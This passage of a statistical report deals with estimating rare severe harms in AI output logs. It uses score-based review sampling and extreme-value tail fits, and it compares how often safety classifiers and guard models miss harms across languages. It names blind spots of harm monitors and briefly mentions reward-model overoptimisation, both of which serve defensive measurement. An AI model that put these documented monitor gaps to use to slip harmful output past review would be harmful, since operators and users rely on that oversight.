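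For a weighted generalized Pareto fit, the standard approach is a *sandwich* formula. Let sᵢ be the slope of one exceedance's log-likelihood with respect to σ and ξ, which measures how strongly that case pulls on the estimates. If the reviewed outputs are independent, the variance of the two estimates is approximately

$$A^{-1}BA^{-1},\qquad A=-\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial(\sigma,\xi)},\qquad B=\sum_i w_i^2\,s_i s_i^{\mathsf T}$$

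A measures how sharply the weighted likelihood peaks, and B measures how far individual cases could have moved the peak. B uses squared weights, which is the important difference from the ordinary formula. If all the weights are equal, they cancel, leaving the ordinary formula. If the weights vary but are unrelated to the size of the excess, the formula uses the effective sample size of the exceedances instead of their number.

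The three-band log shows how much this can matter. With the Neyman split of 3,000 reviews, each harm found has a weight of about 23 in the high band, 113 in the middle band and 507 in the low band. The table compares two plausible samples, assuming the true ξ is 0 and the tail fit starts at the severity where outputs count as harmful.

| | 21 high, 2 middle, 0 low | 21 high, 2 middle, 1 low |
|---|---|---|
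| Harms found | 23 | 24 |
| Sum of weights (true number: 770) | 715 | 1,222 |
| Effective sample size | 14 | 5 |
| Standard error of ξ, treating weights as counts | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Standard error of ξ, from the number of harms found | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Standard error of ξ, from the effective sample size | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The row that treats weights as counts shows the result of using software that counts one harm with a weight of 507 as 507 separate harms. In the second sample, this makes the standard error about 15 times too small.

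A single review can also dominate the fit. With ξ fixed at 0, the estimate of σ is the weighted average excess. If the other 23 harms in the second sample have an average excess of 1 and the low-band harm has an excess of 5, including the low-band harm raises the estimate from 1 to about 2.7.

The first sample looks better, but it contains no low-band harms, as is the case for about 84% of samples with this split. An analyst can therefore only put an upper limit on the number of harms in that band. With no harms found in 1,776 low-band reviews, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 1,500 harmful outputs, twice the true total for the whole log.

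Averaged over many samples, the Neyman split with 3,000 reviews gives the equivalent of about 8 equally weighted exceedances. Reaching 20, the minimum that Belzile and Davison suggest for a fit, would take about 8,000 reviews, and reaching 50 would take about 20,000. Random review would need about 26,000 and 65,000, respectively. Choosing by score therefore requires fewer reviews, but still many more than the 200 accurate runs in the ship study.

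A *bootstrap* is probably the easiest way to combine the uncertainties. The analyst resamples the reviews within each band, recalculates σ, ξ, the share above u and the final severity estimate, and repeats this many times. This accounts for the dependence between the share and the fitted curve, which the ship study's interval leaves out. If one user produced several of the outputs, the analyst should resample users instead of outputs. If the analyst used the data to choose the threshold, they should choose it again in each repetition. With an effective sample size as low as 5, however, neither a bootstrap nor a sandwich formula is reliable.

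### Using the unreviewed scores in the fit

The scores of unreviewed outputs can also make a tail estimate more precise. In *Extreme value statistics in semi-supervised models*, Ahmed, Einmahl and Zhou (2025) start with a small set of cases with both X and Y and a larger set with only X. They first estimate ξ from the Y values alone. They then use the ranks of X in the full data to transform X so that its tail has a known shape, and estimate that shape from the small set. The error in this second estimate shows how unrepresentative the small set's extremes are, and they use it to correct the first estimate.

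They applied this to rainfall at 100 French weather stations, using 546 days of forecasts and 3,458 days of observations to estimate the tail of the forecasts. The estimated variance of ξ fell by 18.5% on average, with reductions from 9% to 35% depending on the station. In simulations where the extremes of X and Y were unrelated, the correction could increase the variance by up to about 10%, so they recommend it only when the data clearly show tail dependence.

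The gain depends on λ. *Variance-reduced extreme value index estimators using control variates in a semi-supervised setting* (Bocquet-Nouaille, Morio and Bobbia, 2025) used 1,000 pairs and 5,000 extra values of X to correct the Hill estimator. The variance fell by 71% when the estimated λ was 0.93 and by 12% when it was 0.41. Both results are close to λ² times the share of X values that have no matching Y. In a log where nearly every output has a score but no review, a λ of 0.5 would reduce the variance by about 25%, which is equivalent to adding a third more reviews.

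Related methods estimate other quantities. *Variance-reduced risk inference in semi-supervised settings* (Einmahl and Peng, 2025) estimates value-at-risk and expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) without modeling the dependence between the two samples. *Parametric multi-fidelity Monte Carlo estimation with applications to extremes* (2024) uses the same two ship codes and combines 100 pairs of heave records with 9,900 additional fast records to estimate the parameters of a distribution for the accurate maxima.

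Ahmed and colleagues and Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues both assume that the pairs are a random sample. Reviews chosen by score aren't a random sample, so an operator can't simply add these corrections to the weighted fit and keep their guarantees. Choosing by score is also likely to save more reviews than these corrections would. In the three-band log, choosing by score makes 3,000 reviews equivalent to about 10,000 random ones, whereas a correction with a λ of 0.5 would make them equivalent to about 4,000.

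### The combined procedure for an AI log

Applied to a log of AI outputs, the procedure would go as follows. The text in italics marks what a step assumes.

1. Define the log and the severity scale, and record which outputs come from the same user or conversation.
2. Score every output.
3. Give every output a positive chance of review. Review all of the very highest-scored outputs, sample the rest in bands, and keep enough reviews in the lowest band to limit its weights. *The split relies on guessed harm rates, but wrong guesses affect only the precision.*
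4. Draw the sample at random and store each output's chance of review, which sets its weight.
5. Have people review the sample without seeing the scores. *This assumes that reviewers judge severity correctly and on a scale fine enough to measure excesses.*
6. Choose a severity threshold u, and use the weights to estimate the share P of outputs above it. This needs no assumption about the shape of the tail.
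7. Calculate the effective sample size of the exceedances and the largest share of the total weight that any one of them holds. If the effective size is below about 20, stop at P and report an upper limit for any band without harms.
8. Fit σ and ξ by weighted likelihood at several thresholds. *This assumes that a generalized Pareto curve describes the excesses above u.*
9. Calculate intervals by repeating steps 6 and 8 on resampled users within each band. *This assumes that the sample contains every kind of harm that matters to the tail, with enough cases to show how much they vary.*
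10. Put P, σ and ξ into the formulas for extreme severities and CVaR. *This assumes that the same curve continues beyond the worst reviewed case.*

Kernel smoothing is unnecessary here because the operator doesn't need the distribution of harmless outputs. The operator also doesn't need to assume that Y is a function of X plus noise, since steps 3 and 4 work for any relation between score and severity. Strong dependence between the two still matters in practice, because without it step 7 will usually end the analysis before the tail fit begins.

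## What happens when the cheap scorer misses harms

A hundred scoring errors can make a weighted estimate much less accurate, even though thousands of others may have almost no effect on it. The table illustrates this with the three-band log, which has 500 harms in the high band, 180 in the middle band and 90 in the low band. It gives the typical error of the estimated total with 1,000 reviews in each band, first for the original scores and then after various changes to them.

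| Change to the scores | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Every score doubles | 41% |
| 10,000 harmless outputs move from the low band to the high band | 42% |
| A random tenth of the outputs get random scores | 51% |
| 100 harmful outputs move from the high band to the low band | 57% |

Doubling every score is harmless if the operator forms bands by rank, and so is any other error that preserves the order.

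False alarms waste some reviews. With 10,000 extra harmless outputs in the high band, reviewers there find one harm per 40 reviews instead of one per 20, which is still enough. Misses do far more damage because a harm's weight rises from 10 to 900 when it moves from the high band to the low band. Random noise does most of its damage the same way, by moving about 60 more harms into the low band.

None of these errors biases the estimate, but giving some outputs no chance of review does. If reviewers skip the low band, the estimate centres on 680 instead of 770, and no weighting can correct that bias.

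Skipping the low band would make this particular estimate more accurate, reducing its root-mean-square error from 41% to 22%. Suppose a band contains L harms and each review there stands for W outputs. Reviewing the band adds a variance of about WL, while skipping it adds a squared bias of L². Skipping therefore gives a smaller error when L is below W, which means when reviewers should expect to find less than one harm. But the operator doesn't know L. If the low band contained 2,000 harms, the estimate without it would still be about 680 and would leave out three quarters of the total.

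### Finding no harms in the low band, or one

Reviewers who read 1,000 low-band outputs have about a 90% chance of finding no harms and a 9% chance of finding exactly one. The table shows a typical sample for each of these two outcomes, both with 50 harms from the high band and 2 from the middle band.

| | No low-band harm | One low-band harm |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated harms in the log (true number: 770) | 680 | 1,580 |
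| 95% interval from the usual formula | 400 to 960 | 0 to 3,400 |
| Harms found | 52 | 53 |
| Effective sample size of those harms | 22 | 3 |

The estimate is right on average, but almost no individual sample gives a figure near 770. Most figures are somewhat too low, and about one in ten is far too high.

The interval from 400 to 960 rests on the assumption that the low band contains no harms. If the band's true harm rate is h, the chance that 1,000 reviews find no harms is about e^(−1000h). This chance falls to 5% when h is 3 in 1,000, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The low band has 900,000 outputs, so finding no harms in the sample is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 2,700 harmful outputs in that band, several times the estimate for the whole log.

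The usual interval contains the true total here only because the low band has so few harms. If the band had 900 harms, about 37% of samples would still contain none of them. Those samples would give much the same interval, which would miss the true total of 1,580.

One low-band harm can also dominate the tail fit, as in the previous section's example. Here it holds 57% of the total weight. If ξ is again fixed at 0 and the other 52 harms have an average excess of 1, the estimated once-in-a-million severity without the low-band harm is 6.5 above the threshold. Including that harm changes the estimate to 4.0 if its excess is 0.2, and to 24 if its excess is 5.

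Letting the data choose ξ gives a different absurd result. If the low-band harm, with severity 5, is the worst in the sample, the best-fitting curve with ξ no lower than −1 is flat and ends at 5. An analyst has to stop the search at −1 because the likelihood has no maximum below it. The estimated once-in-a-million severity is then about 5 rather than 24. Under this fit, no output can be more harmful than the worst one reviewed, and that limit is based on a single review.

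### Good correlation and poor agreement at the extremes

Developers often describe a scorer by its overall correlation with human ratings. That correlation mostly reflects ordinary outputs, so it can be high even when the scorer fails to pick out the most harmful ones.

Let λ(p) be the chance that an output in the top fraction p by score is also in the top fraction p by severity. The tail dependence λ from the previous section is the limit of λ(p) as p goes to zero. If score and severity follow a bivariate normal distribution, λ is zero for every correlation ρ below 1, as *Multidimensional extremal dependence coefficients* (2017) notes. Statisticians call two variables with λ = 0 *asymptotically independent*.

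A second number, the residual coefficient η, describes how fast the agreement disappears. The chance that both score and severity are in their top fraction p shrinks roughly like p^(1/η). According to *Modeling asymptotically independent spatial extremes based on Laplace random fields* (2015), η is (1+ρ)/2 for a bivariate normal. Dividing the joint chance by p gives

$$\lambda(p) \approx \frac{p^{2/(1+\rho)}}{p} = p^{(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)}$$

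up to a factor that changes more slowly. Numerical integration gives the actual values:

| Top fraction p | λ(p), ρ = 0.5 | λ(p), ρ = 0.8 | λ(p), ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 38% | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 19% | 53% |
| 1 in a million | 0.4% | 10% | 43% |

Even when the correlation between score and severity is 0.8, only a tenth of the outputs in the top millionth by score are also in the top millionth by severity.

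Sample data can't establish whether dependence persists in the limit. Wadsworth and Tawn (2013), in *A new representation for multivariate tail probabilities*, point out that two variables can be strongly dependent at every observable level and still be asymptotically independent. According to *A sub-asymptotic model for bivariate threshold exceedances* (2026), true tail dependence is possible only when η is 1, and an η of one half means that no residual dependence remains. An estimate of 0.9 from a few dozen reviewed harms would hardly rule out 1.

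For sampling, though, a limit of zero is a smaller problem than it seems, because what matters is how far down the score ranking the severe outputs fall. In the normal model with ρ = 0.8, 91% of the most severe 1 in 10,000 outputs have scores in the top 1%, so an operator who reviews the top 1% heavily will find many of them. With ρ = 0.5, only 34% have scores that high.

A blind spot in the scorer is worse than the errors in the normal model, and a high λ can hide it. If a scorer ranks 90% of severe outputs perfectly but gives the other 10% ordinary scores, perhaps because they are in a language it handles poorly, its λ is about 0.9, much better than the normal model's zero. But about 9% of severe outputs now fall below the 90th percentile of scores, compared with about 0.1% in the normal model with ρ = 0.8. The blind spot also produces misses with enormous weights, while the normal model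 produces near misses with moderate weights.

Errors at the top of the ranking can also be extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It treats the score as the true value plus an independent error. Its theorem applies when the error has a heavier tail than the true value and a very large sum of two errors almost always comes from one huge error. Selecting ever higher scores then eventually yields outputs with no more true value than average. If the error has a very light tail and the true value has no upper limit, selecting higher scores raises the true value without limit.

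If a harm scorer's errors were heavy-tailed, false alarms would fill the very top of its ranking. Suppose the chance that severity exceeds t is e^(−t), and the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t². An error above 20 is then about a million times as likely as a severity above 20, so a score above 20 is almost certainly a false alarm. Squeezing the scores between 0 and 1 afterwards wouldn't help, because it leaves their order unchanged.

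The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly looked light-tailed, and the researchers say that real errors probably aren't independent of the true value. Operators can also check for this problem easily, because reviewers read many top-scored outputs and will notice if the harm rate stops rising with the score. Reviewers read few outputs in the low band, so operators have no comparable check there.

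### Where scorers miss

Recent tests of safety classifiers show that misses cluster in particular languages and kinds of harm. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages. They measured the share of implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults) that each system missed. They also measured how often a system ranked such a statement above a harmless look-alike, such as a message quoting hate to condemn it. Guessing would give 0.5. The table shows results for two *guard models*, language models trained to flag unsafe text.

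| | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| Implicit hate missed, PolyGuard | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |
| Ranked above look-alikes, Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Ranked above look-alikes, PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

PolyGuard misses a much smaller share of harms, but it flags 57% to 69% of the harmless look-alikes, depending on the language. For choosing a review sample, how well a model ranks outputs matters more than the share it misses, and the two models' rankings are equally poor in Arabic and Hindi.

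A larger model didn't fix this. In the other nine languages, going from the smallest Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) to the 8-billion version raised the average ranking figure from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The larger model also missed more implicit hate in both languages. An operator who chose a scorer by its average performance would have seen an improvement but still had a scorer that worked poorly in Arabic and Hindi.

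These tests are harder than scoring a real log, where few harmless outputs resemble hate speech. They also used the guard models for something other than their intended job of judging requests to a language model and its answers. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that sells a competing safety service.

In a study commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) tested Tuteliq's service on 2,332 synthetic messages. In English, the service caught between 84.9% and 94.1% of harmful messages, depending on the type of harm. The rate varied more with who was speaking. Across all languages, the service caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of third parties' reports of ongoing harm, although Tuzhykov sent these reports without the settings the service offers for them. In Ukrainian, the service caught at least as large a share of harmful messages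 as in English.

Language models' own safeguards also follow no simple rule across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, with the gap varying by type of harm. But Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. Harms and misses can therefore concentrate in unexpected places, so an operator has to measure them for the particular model and scorer.

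The log is a poor place to measure a miss rate. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 cases per language to detect one whose error rate is 20% instead of 10%. To measure miss rates, those cases must all be harmful, and in the three-band log reviewers find one low-band harm per 10,000 reviews. Even with enough cases, the gap between the best and worst languages is misleading, because chance alone produces a gap. With ten languages, 100 cases each and a true error rate of 10% everywhere, the expected gap is 9.2 percentage points.

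A test set contains enough harms to measure a scorer's miss rate, but the rate may be different in the log. Tuzhykov's service caught 93.6% of the harmful messages written by Anthropic's Claude, 89.5% of those by Google's Gemini and 67.9% of those by Alibaba's Qwen (though there were only 28 from Qwen). If a scorer has caught 500 harms, an auditor can estimate the total by dividing 500 by the share it catches. The total is 534 with the Claude figure and 736 with the Qwen figure, so the estimate of uncaught harms is 34 or 236 depending on which model wrote the test messages.

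### When the scorer also blocks outputs

Many operators use a scorer to stop harmful outputs before users see them. If the log contains only what users received, every harmful output in it is one the scorer missed.

If the operator of the three-band log blocks the whole high band, this removes 500 of the 770 harms, which benefits users. But it also removes the harms that were easy to find. The better a scorer works for blocking, the less its scores help reviewers find the harms that remain. With 3,000 reviews in the best split, the error of the estimate rises from 36% of the original total to 88% of the new, smaller total. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 170,000 reviews, compared with about 35,000 before the block.

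The operator should still keep the blocked outputs and their scores. The unblocked outputs are enough to estimate how often users receive harm, but estimating how often the model produces it requires the blocked ones too.

A block is a yes-or-no decision, but the underlying score may still contain useful information. For gambling harm in English, the risk score from Tuzhykov's service separated harmful from harmless messages perfectly, yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones because of its rule for acting on the score. An operator could find nearly all of these misses by reviewing outputs just below the cut-off, but only if the system stores the score as well as the decision.

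Scorers also change over time. During Tuzhykov's study, new releases of the service came out almost daily. Even within one release, 3.2% of messages got a different decision in at least one of three runs. The monitored model changes too, and the differences between Claude, Gemini and Qwen suggest that a new model's writing could raise the miss rate even if the scorer stays the same. Users also change the scorer's inputs by finding new phrasings.

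Drift makes the guessed harm rates out of date, so the split of reviews across score bands gets worse. A weighted estimate still stays unbiased if the operator stores each output's chance of review when drawing the sample. Recalculating the weights later from newer scores would bias the estimate. An output that had a 1 in 900 chance of review keeps a weight of 900, even if next week's scorer would have put it in the high band.

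### What the remedies cost

The most reliable protection is a minimum review rate for every output, whatever its score. A minimum of 1 in 300 means that no weight can exceed 300. The cost depends on the size of the low band:

| Low-band reviews | Weight of each | Chance of finding none of the 90 harms | 95% upper limit if reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 2,700 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 74% | 900 |
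| 10,000 | 90 | 37% | 270 |
| 30,000 | 30 | 5% | 90 |

At two minutes each, 30,000 reviews take 1,000 hours. A large developer could pay for that once a year, but probably not every day. Most operators will have to accept a high upper limit or find a way to shrink the low band.

The operator can use other information to split the low band into groups. It usually already knows each output's language, its topic and whether a user complained, and a second scorer can add more. The next table shows how much several of these would reduce the error with 3,000 reviews if the operator knew the harm rates and divided the reviews among the groups in the best way. The numbers of harms are invented.

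| Extra information about the low band | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 80 of its 90 harms are among 50,000 outputs in languages the scorer reads badly | 26% |
| A second scorer flags 63 of the 90 harms and 4,500 harmless outputs | 27% |
| A second scorer flags 18 of the 90 harms and 4,500 harmless outputs | 34% |
| Users reported 600 outputs, including 30 of the 90 harms | 32% |

Putting languages where the scorer is weak in a separate band requires no extra resources and works as well as adding a good second scorer. It is the obvious remedy to try first if the operator has tested the scorer by language.

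A second scorer helps only if it catches harms that the first one misses. In the better case above, 3,000 reviews with the second scorer are as useful as about 5,100 without it, which saves about 70 hours of reviewing. The second scorer is worth running if scoring 900,000 outputs costs less than those hours. A larger model with a long prompt may be too expensive to run on the whole low band, but the operator could run it on a random sample of the band.

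Running several scorers on every output is a similar idea. Peherstorfer and colleagues proved a bound for mixtures of surrogates that limits the damage when one scorer is bad and another is good, but it gives no protection when all of them are bad in the same place. The two guard models above both do worst in Arabic and Hindi. Together they would miss 31% of implicit hate in Hindi if their misses were independent, and 40% if Qwen3Guard missed everything that PolyGuard missed. Sabadin and colleagues note that the multilingual training data for guard models comes largely from machine translations of English safety data, so shared misses are likely. A scorer with a different origin, such as a classifier trained on native speakers' labels, would probably add more than another guard model.

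Adaptive sampling moves reviews towards the score bands where reviewers have found harms. This works well in the middle band, but reviewers usually find nothing in the low band in the early rounds, so a naive rule takes reviews away from it. Setting a minimum review rate for the low band prevents this.

The rule for when to stop reviewing can also bias the estimate. If reviewers read low-band outputs until they find one harm, then divide one by the number of reviews, the estimate is on average about nine times too high when the true rate is 1 in 10,000, because a chance early find produces a very high estimate. The operator can avoid this bias by fixing the number of reviews in each round in advance and keeping each round's own weights. Reviewers should still look through similar outputs after finding a harm, but those extra finds can't enter the estimate with ordinary weights.

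User reports are valuable because users know things that aren't available to the scorer, such as whether they followed the advice and what happened. Nobody knows the chance that a user reports a given harm, so reports alone can't produce a rate. An operator can instead treat reported outputs as a separate band and sample it like any other, as in the table. The estimate then stays unbiased even if most reports are mistaken. But reports will be scarce for some of the worst harms, because someone who wanted weapon instructions won't complain about getting them, and someone whose delusion the model has confirmed may be grateful. Letting the same scorer sort the reports is also risky, given how many third-party reports Tuzhykov's service missed.

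### What diagnostics can and can't show

The effective sample size is more useful as a warning when it is low than as reassurance when it is high. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue that the usual formula rests on so many assumptions that it may not be a reasonable approximation. In the three-band log, it is misleading. The effective size is 22 for the sample with no low-band harms and 3 for the sample with one, but that one harm is the only evidence that the scorer misses anything.

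A newer diagnostic comes from *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). It fits a generalized Pareto curve, the same curve that describes extreme severities, to the largest *weights*. The steps for S weights are:

1. Take the largest 0.2S or 3√S weights, whichever is fewer.
2. Fit the curve to the amounts by which they exceed the next-largest weight.
3. Replace them with the values that the fitted curve would predict.
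4. Give a warning if the fitted shape, k̂, is above 0.7, or above 1 − 1/log₁₀S when S is less than about 2,000.

For 100 weights, the limit on the shape k is 0.5. When k is above 0.5, the weights have infinite variance. The number of draws needed for an error of about 10% grows like 10^(1/(1−k)), which is 100 when k is 0.5, about 2,000 when k is 0.7 and ten billion when k is 0.9.

This diagnostic suits designs where the chance of review varies continuously with the score. If the chance is proportional to the score, as in Pinterest's system, and the scores are evenly spread near zero, the weights have a k of exactly 0.5. If the scores pile up near zero, as they do when most outputs are harmless, k is closer to 1. A very small minimum chance of review technically makes the variance finite, but Vehtari and colleagues show that k̂ is a useful warning even then.

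With bands, k̂ is almost uninformative. The largest 164 of the 3,000 weights in the three-band sample are all 900, so there is no tail to fit. Using only the weights of the harms found makes more sense, but with 53 harms the fit uses just ten weights, seven of them identical. In the 90% of samples without a low-band harm, none of the harms found has a weight of 900.

The smoothing in step 3 reduces the variance by shrinking the most extreme weights. In a harm estimate, those weights belong to the misses, so shrinking them also lowers the average estimate. If an analyst cut the low-band weight from 900 to 300, the estimate would vary much less, but it would average 710 instead of 770. When the misses are the main concern, it's better to use k̂ as a warning and leave the weights unchanged.

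Some failures don't show up in any diagnostic. Every check on the weights of reviewed harms depends on the harms that reviewers found, so it can't detect a group of harms that the sample happened to miss. The weights also can't reveal harms that reviewers read but didn't recognise. No calculation in this section can detect outputs that never entered the log, for example because the operator deletes certain conversations.

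Comparing two scorers doesn't solve this either. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch both times, and an auditor could do the same with two scorers. Suppose a log contains 1,000 harms, and neither scorer can detect 100 of them. Of the other 900, one scorer flags 600 and the other flags 450, with 300 flagged by both. The estimated total is 600 × 450/300, or 900, and it would still be 900 if there were 10,000 harms that neither scorer could detect.

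Only random review of low-scored outputs can put an upper bound on the number of harms the scorer misses, and with realistic budgets that bound is loose. An operator who reviews 1,000 low-scored outputs and finds no harms should therefore publish both the estimate of 680 harms and the fact that low-scored outputs could contain up to 2,700 more.

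## Whether severity ratings can support a tail fit

Peaks-over-threshold fitting uses how far each severity exceeds a threshold, so it needs a continuous scale that extends well above that threshold. Reviewers usually pick one of a few ordered grades instead, on a scale that ends at the worst grade.

### What happens when severity comes in grades

The StrongREJECT judge, a language model fine-tuned to grade answers to harmful requests, can return only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate how often models comply with such requests. They counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful, so every harmful output has a severity of either 0.75 or 1.

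Suppose half the harmful outputs score 0.75 and half score 1, and an analyst fits a generalized Pareto curve to their excesses over 0.5. If the analyst keeps ξ at −1 or above, the best-fitting curve is flat and ends at exactly 1. That endpoint is the top of the judge's scale, so it doesn't measure how bad the outputs can get. More generally, according to Zhou, if some outputs sit at the top of a bounded scale, the fitted ξ goes to −1 as the threshold approaches the top.

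A more careful analyst could treat each grade as a range, so that the top grade means "at least this bad". This removes the artificial limit, but two grades hold too little information. The data show only what share of harmful outputs is in the top grade, while the curve has two unknowns, σ and ξ. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful and a fifth of those get the top grade. Each of these curves fits perfectly:

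| ξ | σ, in grade widths | Predicted share in the top grade | Once-in-a-million severity, in grade widths above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.73 | 20% | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 20% | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 20% | 11.2 |

More reviews would not help to choose between them. Determining both σ and ξ requires three harmful grades, and checking the fit requires a fourth. A five-grade scale that starts at "none" has only four harmful grades, so the tail would have to begin at the mildest harm. The analyst would also have to assume how far apart the grades are.

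Statisticians do have a version of the method for discrete data. Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Discrete Extremes*, take the chance of being exactly k units above the threshold to be

$$\bar G(k)-\bar G(k+1),\qquad k=0,1,2,\dots$$

where Ḡ(k) is the generalized Pareto chance of an excess above k. In their simulations this beat the ordinary curve when the data had many ties, and the two did about equally well otherwise. The researchers applied it to word frequencies, tornado outbreaks and multiple births. But they considered only quantities with no upper limit, so their method could suit the number of people an output harms but not a grade from 1 to 5.

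Grades also violate the condition of the theorem behind the curve, because the share of outputs at or above each grade falls too sharply from one grade to the next. For example, if one output in 500 gets either of the top two grades and one in 2,000 gets the top grade, no grade cutoff separates the worst one in 1,000. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) covers this problem for common discrete distributions.

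Published human scales are just as coarse. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated bad medical advice on a World Health Organization scale of none, mild, moderate, severe and death. That scale may be enough for advice about one patient, but in a log of all kinds of outputs, advice that kills one person and instructions that kill a thousand would get the same grade.

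In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to rate 4,249 possible actions in 100 medical consultations on a nine-point scale. The scale runs from actions a doctor should avoid to actions a doctor should take, and the middle three points mean "uncertain", which leaves only three levels of harm in each direction (mild, moderate and severe).

These two medical studies also resolve disagreement between raters in opposite ways. The first used the more severe label when two clinicians disagreed. Wu and colleagues counted a harm as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise lowered it by one level. Suppose raters independently call a truly severe case severe 80% of the time and a milder case severe 10% of the time. If one case in 100 is truly severe, the first rule would label about 20% of cases severe and the second about 0.6%.

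### Zhou's test of a continuous score

Automated scorers can give continuous severity scores, which avoids ties. Zhou tested whether ξ, estimated from such scores, can distinguish language models that otherwise look equally harmful. Four open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each completed 30,000 prompts from a standard toxicity dataset. Detoxify, a text classifier, then gave each completion a probability of being toxic.

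Zhou fixed five checks before the full runs. To compare two models:

1. Their average severities must be nearly equal, with the whole 95% interval for the difference inside a narrow band.
2. The same must hold for *tail value at risk* (CVaR), here for the worst tenth of outputs.
3. Each model must have at least 500 exceedances.
4. A goodness-of-fit test must not reject the generalized Pareto curve for either model.
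5. Each model's ξ must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentile points up or down.

Two models count as different only if both pass, their intervals for ξ don't overlap, and their estimates of ξ differ by more than 0.10. No pair met all these conditions. Three results initially looked like discoveries, but each failed a check.

The first came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts. Adding random noise to one model's input raised its ξ by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97. The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition, so this difference was about as large as its standard error. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. All the pilot fits passed the goodness-of-fit test, so only the third check would have prevented someone from publishing the result.

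In the full runs, all four models appeared to have extremely heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. This can't be right, because a positive ξ implies a tail with no upper limit, and Detoxify's probabilities stop at 1. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the curve for three of the four models. For one of them, Mistral-Nemo, ξ was 1.21 when fitted to scores above the 95th percentile and −1.01 when fitted to scores above the 99th, where many scores bunched just below 1.

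Zhou's repair was to replace each probability s with its *logit*:

$$s' = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The new scale stretches the crowded region near 1 and has no upper limit. A probability of 0.99 becomes 4.6, and 0.999 becomes 6.9. On this scale, the curve passed the test for all four models at the 99th percentile, and ξ was between −0.18 and 0, so the earlier heavy tails had come from the probability scale.

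The third false discovery appeared on the logit scale. At the 97th percentile, two models passed the first four checks and had clearly different values of ξ, 0.139 apart. None of the other four thresholds gave a positive result. One model's ξ varied a lot with the threshold, and the pair failed the fifth check.

### How many exceedances a comparison needs

Zhou derives a minimum sample size from the standard error of ξ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

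$$k \ge \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1+\xi)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

exceedances. For a difference of 0.10 and a ξ near 0, this is about 1,570. Above the 95th percentile, that takes 31,400 prompts per model, so Zhou's 30,000 were slightly too few. Halving the difference quadruples the requirement.

The formula is for an ordinary significance test, and Zhou's rule is stricter. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances, the rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only 46% of the time. The detection rate reached 80% for differences of about 0.15.

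The negative result is weaker than these figures suggest. Zhou's final comparison used the 99th percentile, where 30,000 prompts give only about 300 exceedances, fewer than the third check requires. By the formula, a difference in ξ must be about 0.23 or larger to be reliably detectable with 300 exceedances. Only one pair of models matched closely enough on the first two checks, and their values of ξ differed by 0.095, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

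Zhou also acknowledges that the study used one dataset and four models, and that no real pair of models has yet passed all the checks, so nobody knows how the checks perform on a genuine difference outside simulations. Zhou chose the logit scale and the final threshold after seeing the data, and argues that these choices made a positive finding less likely in this study but that similar choices could help produce one in another.

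A second scorer measured how improbable each completion was under another language model. This score had no upper limit, but the goodness-of-fit test still rejected the curve for every model. Some of the most improbable completions were fragments of web code and boilerplate. Removing the limit on a score isn't enough if its extreme values come from different kinds of text, as they did here.

Human review would make such comparisons much harder. The three-band log contains 770 harmful outputs in a million, so even reviewing all of it would give only half the exceedances needed to detect a difference of 0.10.

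For scores like Detoxify's, Zhou recommends tail value at risk over ξ. Nitsure and colleagues had already proposed ranking language models by this measure in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2024), and their rankings differed from those based on average win rates. An analyst can estimate tail value at risk without fitting a curve if the sample contains enough of the tail, which is easy to achieve for the worst tenth of outputs but not for the worst millionth.

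### Why the logit does not repair human grades

The logit worked because Detoxify gave slightly different scores to outputs near the top. But fifty outputs that humans graded 5 stay tied under any formula. If the analyst rescales grades to run from 0 to 1, the logit of the top grade is infinite.

Even for Detoxify, the differences that the logit stretches may have little to do with harm. In Zhou's three examples, a quoted argument among passengers scored 0.9978, a fictional threat of murder 0.9956 and a rant about a football team 0.9951. On the logit scale these become 6.1, 5.4 and 5.3, which puts the argument well above the murder threat. Detoxify's score is the probability it assigns to a text being toxic, so a mild insult can score very high. A ξ near 0 on this scale therefore describes the tail of Detoxify's scores, and the tail of harm may have a different shape.

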